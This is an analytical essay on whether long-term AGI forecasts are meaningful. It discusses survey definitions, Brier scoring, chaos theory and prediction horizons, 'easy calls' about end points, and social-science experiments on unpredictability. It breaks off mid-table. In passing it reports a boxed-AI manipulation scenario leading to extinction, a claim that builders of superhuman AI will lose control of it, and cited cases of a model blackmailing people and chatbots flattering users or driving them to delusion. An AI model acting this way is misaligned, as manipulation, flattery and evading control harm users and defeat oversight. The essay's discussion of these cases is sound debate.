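# Can the long-term course of AI be forecast, and are predictions about AGI of any use?

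## What an AGI forecast claims, and what would make it useful

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. People have predicted when it will arrive since the field began. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces these predictions back to a poll of people who attended the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s. Today they come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of practised forecasters, prediction markets, and models that extrapolate computing power or test scores. Investors, governments and students choosing a career use them. Many are long-term forecasts, meaning that they concern events more than five years away, and people disagree about whether such forecasts are worth anything.

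Some people argue that the path to AGI depends on events too small for anyone to foresee, such as a hunch that happens to work, a funding decision, a war, or a quarrel inside a company. Each of these changes what happens next, and the differences grow over time. If AI develops like that, a fifteen-year forecast is no better than a guess, however careful the method, and it may do harm because people can mistake a precise number for knowledge. Some forecasters concede part of this. The blogger thezvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that when growth is exponential, small changes in its acceleration can dramatically change when or how things happen. AGI is also unprecedented, so forecasters have no past cases to estimate from.

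The other camp agrees that nobody can foresee the details but argues that the odds still depend on things people can measure. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name three inputs they think are informative: the growth of computing power, which follows from hardware economics; capital spending, where investors have their own money at stake; and scaling laws, the fairly regular relation between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. This camp's second argument doesn't depend on forecasts being accurate. A government planning a school curriculum or a power grid already acts on some expectation about AI, and others can check that expectation only if the government states it as a forecast.

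### Date, path and result

An AGI forecast can be about when AGI arrives, how it is reached, or what effects it has. Forecasts of how it is reached cover which methods succeed, which companies or countries get there, the order in which abilities appear, and whether they come slowly or in a burst. Forecasts of its effects cover wages, the balance of power or human survival. A person can be well informed about one of these three subjects and know nothing about the others.

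Chess is a clean example. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, the extrapolation had a program overtaking Garry Kasparov, then the leading player, in 1997, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat him. Someone who had only that graph would have known the year. They would have had no idea whether the winner would come from a university or a computer company, or whether it would win by fast search on special chips or by something closer to human judgement. Nor could they have told whether people would still care about chess afterwards. (They do.)

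Gruetzemacher and colleagues present this success as an exception among AI forecasts, which were mostly not very effective. They suspect the forecast succeeded because chess strength has an accepted measure, which machine intelligence in general lacks.

Conversely, a labour economist may be unable to predict AGI's arrival to within thirty years and still know a good deal about which occupations consist mainly of work it could do. Some forecasts of AGI's effects include no date. AI Impacts is a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

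A forecast date needs to be tied to a particular stage. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The gaps between stages vary widely. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

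### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI matter because they differ in how much human work the AI must do, which humans it must beat, at what price, and whether physical work counts. Sarma and colleagues use a broad definition. The AI Impacts survey covers two milestones, "high-level machine intelligence" and the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most detailed wording. It covers a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

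| Source | What has to be true | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues (RAND) | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of domains | No forecast of their own |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence, via Portfolio | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour, via Portfolio | Every occupation could be automated | 50% by 2098 |
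| Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

A system that did a lawyer's work superbly at four times a lawyer's fee would pass the panel's cost test but fail the survey's. A system that could design a bridge but not lay a brick could also meet the panel's definition, but the survey's would exclude it because it requires machines to do "every task".

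An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation can be automated. In the two AI Impacts rows, the date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for doing every task. Yet the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, puts it 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues, discussing the 69-year gap in the 2023 round, explain that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. That is doubtful, because Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a news account of the same round, describes the question as one about when full automation becomes technically possible. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the newer survey find the size of the gap unclear and suspect that definitions and wording explain part of it. Anyone who quotes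 a single median from such a survey should keep in mind that two questions that ought to have nearly the same answer can yield medians half a century apart.

Even the label "high-level machine intelligence" has two meanings in Sarma and colleagues. One is outperforming humans at every task, and the other, a far lower bar, is doing most professions as well as a typical human. If the bar is low enough, the event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as any system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists. The sample is small, but no one answering the expert panel's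 question could sensibly have said the same.

The panel's 2050 also needs careful reading. It is the median year *on the condition* that a majority of panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert rates at 80%. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.5, or a 40% chance by 2050. Even odds come somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the conditional probability reaches 75% and the overall one 60%. (This is rough, since the two medians need not belong to the same expert.)

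Subject to those cautions, AGI forecasts in late 2026 varied very widely. In October the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) with the line "AGI 2027." On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a deliberate slowdown, they all expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028. Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027 in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, and Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. The expert panel's conditional median is 23 years later than Benaich's date.

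### Scoring a probability

A date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so careful forecasters state probabilities. But a single outcome can rarely prove a probability wrong. An event given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so judging a forecaster takes many questions with known answers.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events then happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events she rated at 70%, about 70% came about. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, where 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

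Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p the stated probability and o the outcome. A perfect score is 0, lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

In 2025, the State of AI Report predicted, among other things, that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard of AI models. When the report's predictions were graded a year later, one had. The report also predicted that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch, but none did. A third prediction was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI shopping agents and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Benaich's team found evidence of neither. Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, put a probability on each of these three predictions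 in advance. A third, Carl, knows nothing about AI and looks up the base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened before. Of the 59 predictions that the report had already graded, 31 had come fully true, so Carl answers 53% every time.

| Prediction | Outcome | Anna: probability, squared gap | Ben: probability, squared gap | Carl: probability, squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
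| Chinese lab leads | 1 | 70%, 0.09 | 95%, 0.00 | 53%, 0.22 |
| AI-generated game tops Twitch | 0 | 10%, 0.01 | 30%, 0.09 | 53%, 0.28 |
| AI agents pass 5% of sales | 0 | 20%, 0.04 | 90%, 0.81 | 53%, 0.28 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.05** | **0.30** | **0.26** |

Ben leaned the right way on two of the three questions and came closest of anyone on the first, but he still loses to Carl because his one confident mistake added a penalty of 0.81, more than Carl's three errors combined. Carl will be well calibrated over the years if about half of such predictions keep coming true, even though he cannot tell a likely prediction from an unlikely one. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster can make that distinction. Anna wins either because she can make it or because she was lucky, and three questions are far too few to know which.

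AGI will arrive once, if at all, and until then nobody can have a record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. People can score forecasts on nearer questions, as Todd (2026) did for the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but skill over eighteen months may not carry over to twenty years. Carl can't look up a base rate either, because there are no past AGIs.

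Some forecasts cannot be scored. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, observes that the other eight predictions on Benaich's latest list concern events that someone could check, whereas "AGI 2027" has no definition. At the end of 2027, one reader could say it came true and another could say it failed, and neither could prove the other wrong. Lee grants that leaving the term undefined may be the honest option, since the definition chosen largely determines the answer.

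### Two senses of "useful"

Anna's forecasts are useful in the sense that they beat a simple baseline, which may be a base rate, as with Carl, or the assumption that last year's trend continues. A forecast is useful in a second sense if somebody makes a better decision with it than without it. A forecast can easily be useful in one of these senses but not the other.

The chess extrapolation was accurate to the year, but probably few people in 1995 should have acted differently because of it. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They want more questions of the form "how does the timeline change if we do this?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes a similar case for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event supposing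 that another happens, but warns that they can reflect mere correlation. For example, if countries passed strict AI laws mostly after accidents, "if a strict law passes, expect more accidents" would be a good forecast but a bad argument against the law. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a group of experts to rate research questions in 2020, and also found that making forecasts useful for guiding action was among the highest priorities.

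A forecast can also help someone make a decision even if it doesn't beat any baseline. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding, and work out a response. Whether a wrong forecast does any harm depends on what people did because of it and how that turns out if AGI arrives later than expected. A company that secures its models against theft because it expects AGI in 2027 still benefits from that security if AGI takes until 2050, but a student who drops out of medical school on the same expectation may have made a serious mistake.

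The two camps are partly arguing about different questions. Sceptics dispute the accuracy of AGI forecasts, but even if they are completely right, preparing for a range of dates could still be sensible. Their opponents sometimes assume that because a planning exercise is useful, the dates in it are reliable. Someone who enters a forecast such as "40% by 2050" into a cost-benefit calculation needs it to be accurate as well as thought-provoking.

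## The theory of chaos and what it rules out

People who think that small events make AI's future impossible to predict often cite the butterfly effect, the idea that a butterfly flapping its wings could determine whether a storm forms weeks later. The idea comes from chaos theory, a branch of mathematics that sets exact limits on prediction in the systems it covers. AI development may or may not be one of those systems.

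The meteorologist Edward Lorenz started the field with *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), in which he studied equations that describe moving fluids, including a simple set for convection. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting state always leads to the same future. Yet Lorenz found that solutions which never settle into a repeating cycle are ordinarily unstable, so two slightly different starting states can evolve into considerably different ones, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the paper's title excited nobody, and Lorenz did not use the word "chaos" in it.

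Lorenz concluded that because weather observations are always inaccurate and incomplete, "precise very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent," in a passage that Extreme Juxtaposition's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow (nonfiction)* reproduces. He meant "precise" to refer to the state of the atmosphere at one particular instant in the distant future, so forecasters can still predict much else.

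### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the present state is off by a small amount d. In a chaotic system the error grows, on average, by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. After a time t it has grown to

d · exp(λt)

where λ (lambda), the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Let D be the size of error at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast fails when d · exp(λt) = D. Dividing by d and taking logarithms gives

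t = ln(D/d) / λ

This t is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from past averages. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with one extra constant.

The forecast horizon is inversely proportional to the growth rate λ, but it depends only on the logarithm of the initial error d. If errors grew half as fast, the horizon would double. Each halving of the initial error adds only ln(2)/λ, the time an error takes to double. Large improvements in measurement therefore extend forecasts of a chaotic system only a little.

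Weather forecasting fits this pattern. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that beyond about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical climate data for the same place. They also note that short-range forecasts appear to have improved linearly. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially, while forecasting gets exponentially harder with each extra day ahead.

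### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) works out a cleaner case, in which a ball bounces between three round disks at the top of a pinball table. He removes friction, slope and bumpers, so the ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. If this simplified game can't be predicted, a real one can't be either.

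Two balls moving on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit the curved side of a disk at slightly different places. The surface faces in slightly different directions at those places, so the balls leave at an angle to each other of at least 2d/R, where R is the disk's radius. They then travel at least the gap L between two disks before the next collision, and by then they are at least (2L/R) · d apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce.

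An error the size of an atom (a ten-billionth of a metre) grows to about 0.04 mm after eight bounces and 2.4 cm after twelve. That is more than the disk's radius, so if one ball hits the centre of the disk, another that started an atom's width away misses it. Aiming more precisely can't prevent this, because below the size of an atom, the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics means that fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

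Counting time in bounces makes λ equal to ln 5, or about 1.61. Suppose a player knows the ball's position to within one millionth of a disk's width and regards the forecast as lost once the error is as wide as the disk. The horizon is

ln(1,000,000) / ln 5 = 13.82 / 1.61 ≈ 8.6 bounces

With instruments a thousand times more precise, the player could predict about 4.3 more bounces (ln(1,000)/ln 5). Nobody could use such instruments, since they would have to locate the ball to less than the width of an atom. These horizons are also generous, because the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce and Heninger leaves out any error in the ball's speed.

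Some people are nevertheless very good at pinball. According to Heninger, professionals repeatedly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where nobody can predict its path.

### From pinball to AGI

Heninger's essays concern what a superintelligence, an AI with arbitrarily high mental ability, could predict, not whether people can forecast AGI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) opens with a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in human extinction. Chaos makes such a plan ridiculous, because the chain would at some point depend on something that no intelligence can predict. The page is explicitly a starting point for discussion, not a list of conclusions.

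Heninger and Johnson draw one conclusion that bears on AGI forecasts, which is that copying a human brain in software may be far harder than people assume, or impossible, if neurons amplify tiny disturbances. Some forecasters treat the difficulty of making such a copy as an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, and a higher bound should lead them to put more weight on AGI being extremely hard. This is a reason to revise a forecast, so only people who already have one can act on it. It has little force for anyone who expects AGI to come from systems that don't copy the brain.

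Using chaos against human forecasts of AGI is therefore a further step, and it needs an argument of its own:

1. Small differences in the state of AI development today grow into large differences later.
2. They grow so fast that the prediction horizon is a few years, not several decades.
3. Nobody can observe the present state well enough to extend the horizon by much.
4. The differences that grow affect what people want to forecast, such as AGI's date, and do not average out.
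5. So a long-term forecast of AGI is no better than a guess.

Small differences do grow inside a single training run. Engineers build a neural network by starting from random numbers, called weights, and adjusting them in many small steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to otherwise identical runs and measured how far apart the networks ended up. They compared the networks' weights, both directly and after matching up equivalent neurons, and their internal activity. They also checked whether performance got worse along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Early in training, in what they call the "chaotic" phase, even tiny changes reliably made the runs diverge. The effect faded rapidly as training went on.

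This is the closest thing to a measurement of chaos in AI, but it supports the sceptics less than the paper's title suggests. Two networks can have quite different weights and still be about equally capable. The scaling laws that optimistic forecasters rely on hold even though no one could predict a model's individual weights.

A training run is also a very small part of AI development, which includes companies, investors and governments. AI Impacts' page lists markets, traffic and food webs among the systems that look unpredictable but are hard to prove chaotic. The best proofs of chaos are for fluids. The next section covers experiments on chance in social outcomes, which are better evidence about human affairs than fluid mechanics is. The premise that small differences grow is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds for AI development as a whole.

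**Do they grow fast enough?** Chaotic systems differ enormously in speed, as the estimates from Heninger, Johnson and AI Impacts show.

| System | How far ahead prediction can reach |
|---|---|
| Pinball between three disks | 12 bounces at the very best |
| Activity of a particular brain, where it is chaotic | About a second |
| Weather | About 10 days |
| Slow convection in the Earth's mantle, if chaotic | Probably 100,000 years or more |
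| AI development | Unknown |

Calling AI development "chaotic" does not establish how far ahead it can be forecast, because nobody has measured its error growth rate, λ. There is not even an agreed quantity for the state of a whole field of research, as there is for a pinball's position, which can be measured in centimetres. Without λ the formula gives no horizon, and the result depends heavily on the value one assumes. Suppose that forecasters' error about the present state of AI is 1% of the error that would make their forecast useless. The forecast then lasts between six and seven years if errors double every year, but sixty-six years if they double every ten.

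For technology trends, measured forecast errors grow more slowly than exponentially. Ganguly argues that no reasoning system can compute its own prediction horizon for every possible chaotic environment. His proof is only a sketch, and even if it holds, it doesn't rule out estimating the horizon of one particular system. Meteorologists do that by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. AI forecasters could try the same, but a long-term forecast takes more than five years to check.

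This is the weakest part of the argument, because a sceptic who says that chaos makes a fifteen-year forecast worthless is relying on a number that nobody has.

The sceptics have good reason to doubt that better information would help much. Companies keep their best results secret, and some of the events that matter are ideas that researchers haven't had yet. If errors do grow exponentially, making forecasters' information a thousand times more accurate would extend their forecasts only by the time it takes errors to double ten times.

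But forecasters can keep measuring. Meteorologists issue a new forecast every day from new observations, so someone planning a picnic three weeks from now can check again later. A government that can put off part of a decision about AI can also wait for newer forecasts, but that doesn't help a government that must decide this year about a power station with a forty-year life.

People can also steer a chaotic system without being able to predict it far ahead. AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, which lets people partly control the weather provided that they keep adjusting what they do as the uncertainty grows. AI companies constantly make similar corrections, such as trying another method when one fails or replacing a researcher who leaves. If several rich companies keep working towards the same goal, they may well reach it, though setbacks will affect how quickly, and governments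 or rivals may push the other way.

### Weather and climate

Even if the first three premises are true, the sceptics still need the fourth, that the growing differences affect what people want to forecast and don't average out. The standard reply is that climate is predictable although weather isn't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day ten years from now, but July will probably be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that in relatively simple chaotic systems, it can be possible to predict how often each kind of event happens even when nobody can predict particular events.

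On this view, which company first builds AGI, and in which week, is like the weather. The total computing power available to AI companies in five years is closer to climate, since it adds up thousands of separate decisions and bad luck in one place can offset good luck in another. The rough date of AGI falls somewhere between the two. Accidents should largely cancel out if the date depends mainly on the sum of many small advances, but not if it depends on one missing idea.

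The distant future is also sometimes easier to predict than the near future. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying within a minute, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. For the same reason, it may be easier to predict whether AGI will exist by 2100 than whether it will exist by 2035, but only if something keeps pushing development towards AGI throughout that time, as the laws of physics keep the atom prone to decay.

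The comparison with climate has limits. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the pattern changes unpredictably over time, as if July's usual temperature were different from one decade to the next. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts. Climate forecasters also have long records, and their projections for 2100 depend on assumptions about how much carbon people will emit. AI has only a short record, during which computing power, money and methods have kept changing.

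Multistability is the more worrying of the two for forecasts of AGI's *effects*. The world might settle into one pattern if governments agree early to control AI together, and into another if they race. If a small event decides which pattern emerges, an average of the two describes neither. A forecaster can still give odds for each, but has to defend them by argument rather than by counting cases.

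### Does the argument prove too much?

A common objection to arguments from chaos is that they would rule out planning, which people plainly do when they build bridges and run pension funds. Chaotic systems are everywhere, nobody can predict one for long, and planning requires prediction, so by the same reasoning people couldn't plan anything.

Critics have mostly objected to Heninger's claims about superintelligence. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that even if an idealised table with no players is unpredictable, that shows nothing about how skilled a player could become. Heninger already concedes much of this in describing professional players, who score without predicting the chaotic parts of the game at all.

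The objection applies equally to sceptics of AGI forecasts if all they claim is that small events have large consequences. Small events have large consequences in chess programming too, yet Russell and Norvig's rating curve gave the right year. They extended it by only two years, however, which is well short of a long-term forecast. Sceptics can answer the objection by saying how AGI is different. They might argue that its date depends on a few rare insights, or that its effects depend on who develops it first. But those are claims about AI, and chaos theory can't establish them.

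### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further with the idea that end points can be predictable. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) separates "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their two examples. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery will draw, but someone who buys one ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate the path of each molecule when an ice cube falls into hot water, but the ice will melt.

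*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is relatively easy to predict that a technology will eventually arrive, if the laws of physics allow it, but hard to predict when. *Book Review*, a sympathetic online review, quotes the short version: "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." The book gives no date for superintelligence and doesn't claim to know whether ten years remain. The main prediction it treats as easy, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

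Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know only the result, not the date or the path, so their position does not support people who publish dates for AGI.

Their examples show when an end point can be predicted without knowing the path. We can be confident that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, because nearly all the possible draws are losing ones. We can also be confident that ice in a glass of water will melt, because in nearly all the ways the molecules can end up, the ice has melted. But if we don't know how a coin will land, we can't be more than 50% confident in either side. An end point is easy to predict only if almost every path leads there, and anyone who makes such a prediction has to show that this is the case.

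Yudkowsky and Soares base their confident prediction about superintelligence on the unpredictability of its goals, as in the lottery example. They think that training leaves an AI with preferences that are practically impossible to predict, and that very few of the possible preferences would leave room for people. But the number of possible goals matters less than how often training produces each of them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that training adjusts every weight in a network directly, which ties the result closely to the training data. If they are right, training favours goals that leave room for people. This dispute is about how machines learn, and sensitivity to initial conditions doesn't settle it.

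Readers who accept part of the book split on this point. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less persuaded that it certainly would. He also dislikes that the ice-cube comparison hints at the confidence we have in a natural law. He still thinks nobody should build a superintelligence, whether the probability of disaster is 10% or 90%. Easy predictions also sometimes fail. Quirk points to an example in the book, Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash when the easy prediction was that she would die.

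### Can anyone test a claim about an end point?

Someone who predicts only the final outcome can't be proved wrong until then. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should have consequences for the AIs that already exist, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models and have declared each new finding compatible with their views after the fact.

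In an online appendix that Barnett and colleagues discuss, Yudkowsky and Soares list present-day evidence, such as a model that blackmailed people, a chatbot that began flattering its users after an update, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They say they would expect such behavior if AIs had alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are thoroughly human, and that the cases are rare. Both sides can fit the list to their own theory, so it does little to decide between them. For evidence like this to count, each side would have to say beforehand what it expects not to see.

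Other defenders answer that some end points are easier to predict than what comes before. Chemists can often name the stable products of a reaction even when they can barely observe the intermediate stages. Someone playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Critics respond that chemists have independent reasons to expect a stable end state, and that the chess comparison assumes a contest with two sides, opposed interests and a machine with the goal of winning. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether AGI will bring about such a contest.

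Another answer is that the difficulty applies equally to optimists. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both expect powerful, general AI and disagree only about whether it ends in catastrophe. They predict the same things up to the point where the catastrophe would happen, so the optimist's view is as untested as the pessimist's. This is fair, but it only shows that the record so far doesn't justify much confidence in either view.

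The most reasonable standard lies between the two demands. Someone who claims to know where AI is heading should be able to predict some of what will happen on the way, but need not predict everything a critic asks about. In the same way, an astronomer who says an asteroid will strike the Earth in ten years should be able to say where it will be next month, even if she doesn't know its colour.

The same problem affects the mildest easy call, that somebody will eventually build AGI. No observation can refute it, since there is always more time, and it is nearly useless to a student choosing a career. Adding "by 2040" makes the claim testable and useful, but it is then a hard call by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account.

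### When there are no odds

People sometimes confuse chaos with Knightian uncertainty, a different and more radical idea. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Drawing a ball from an urn of fifty red and fifty black balls is a risk. If nobody knows which colours are in the urn, or how many balls of each, someone can still say "50% red", but nothing they know about the urn justifies the number.

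Chaos rules out detailed forecasts but may still allow us to predict probabilities. Nobody can predict where the pinball will be after thirteen bounces, but someone who has watched thousands of games can say how often it ends up in each part of the table. Past the prediction horizon, a weather forecaster relies on seasonal averages, which still give valid probabilities. Chaos leads to Knightian uncertainty only in the worst cases, when the statistics shift unpredictably.

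The two ideas also call for different kinds of proof. Anyone can check Heninger's limit of twelve bounces with a page of geometry. "There are too many possibilities, so nobody can put odds on AGI" is a general claim with no calculation behind it, though it may still be right. AGI has never happened, so a forecaster looking past her prediction horizon has no equivalent of the seasonal averages that weather forecasters fall back on. The lack of precedent is therefore a better argument for the sceptics than the butterfly effect, and it doesn't require AI development to be chaotic.

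The usual reply is that people have to act on some expectation anyway. That doesn't show that the expectation is any good.

Knightian uncertainty applies to every forecast about AGI, including the reassuring ones. A sceptic who says that no one can put a probability on AGI by 2030 cannot consistently call it unlikely.

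## Evidence on whether small events change the course of technology

AGI has no precedent, and nobody can rerun the history of AI to find out whether a different hunch or quarrel would have changed its course. But sociologists have rerun smaller histories, and historians have counted how often two people invent the same thing. This work tests whether small differences grow and whether they affect what people want to forecast, as the argument from chaos assumes.

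### Eight charts from the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, often called Music Lab, and described it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", each showing how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the final charts could differ only because of who happened to arrive early and what they picked.

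The charts differed a lot. Watts gave an example in the *New York Times* in 2007. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among listeners who saw no download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. In a second run, the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over the page, which made people copy each other more. Hits became bigger and harder to predict. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A later version with 2,930 participants, who had rather different tastes, gave similar results.

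In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among people who chose alone. Someone who understood the experiment could have predicted that there would be big hits and ruled out the worst songs, but could not have named the winner.

The closest parallel in AI is probably the competition for users, since people often choose a chatbot because their colleagues use it. This parallel is more relevant to the path to AGI than to its date. The songs in Music Lab stayed the same throughout, whereas an AI company can spend the money that popularity brings on better models, so early luck with customers could affect what it is able to build.

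### Good data and poor predictions

The researchers created the unpredictability in Music Lab, whereas the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well people can predict outcomes in ordinary life. Salganik and many co-authors reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child and recorded almost 13,000 variables. The organisers gave 160 teams the data up to age nine, along with the outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The teams then predicted six outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

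The organisers scored each entry by comparing its squared errors with those of someone who gives the average every time:

R² = 1 − (team's squared errors) / (squared errors from always giving the average)

A perfect entry scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored roughly 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The teams also tended to make their biggest mistakes on the same families, whatever method they used.

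An R² of 0.05 for eviction is only a small improvement over predicting the same probability for every family. About 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy. Predicting 6% for every family gives a Brier score of 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 improves that to 0.054. According to the same paper, R² is hard to compare between outcomes with such different frequencies (23% of caregivers had taken part in job training), so the ranking of the six outcomes is less reliable than the finding that scores were generally low.

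The teams may have predicted poorly because they lacked the right information, so their results don't prove that lives depend on chance. To find out what the teams had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study in depth. The researchers think the sources of unpredictability in these families' stories may apply broadly.

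A prediction can fail because the forecaster's data or model is inadequate, which someone can fix, or because the system is inherently unpredictable. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter, and their best models explained less than half of the variation, despite extensive data on users, content and past performance. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network whose rules they knew. Even there, a slight error in estimating how appealing a post was considerably reduced the maximum possible accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit on accuracy is close to what they had achieved with real posts, and probably lower in systems where data are harder to get.

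Sceptics can fairly point out that AGI is a single case, like one family or one post, and that these forecasters predicted single cases badly. But several companies are trying to build AGI, so one may succeed where another fails, whereas a family has only one history. AGI forecasters are worse off than the 160 teams in another respect, because the teams knew roughly how many families would be evicted from the half of the answers the organisers had given them.

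### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur described how an accident could have lasting effects. Some technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, because users share files, write software and train one another. Arthur called this increasing returns. If two such technologies compete, a chance lead attracts customers, which increases the lead.

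A small example shows how it works. Customers arrive one at a time, and a coin toss decides whether each prefers technology A or technology B. Customers value their favourite at 10 and the other at 7.5, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 1 to its value. Someone who prefers B will therefore buy A only if

7.5 + (sales of A) > 10 + (sales of B)

which happens once A is three sales ahead.

| Customer | Prefers | Buys | Sales of A | Sales of B |
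|---|---|---|---|---|
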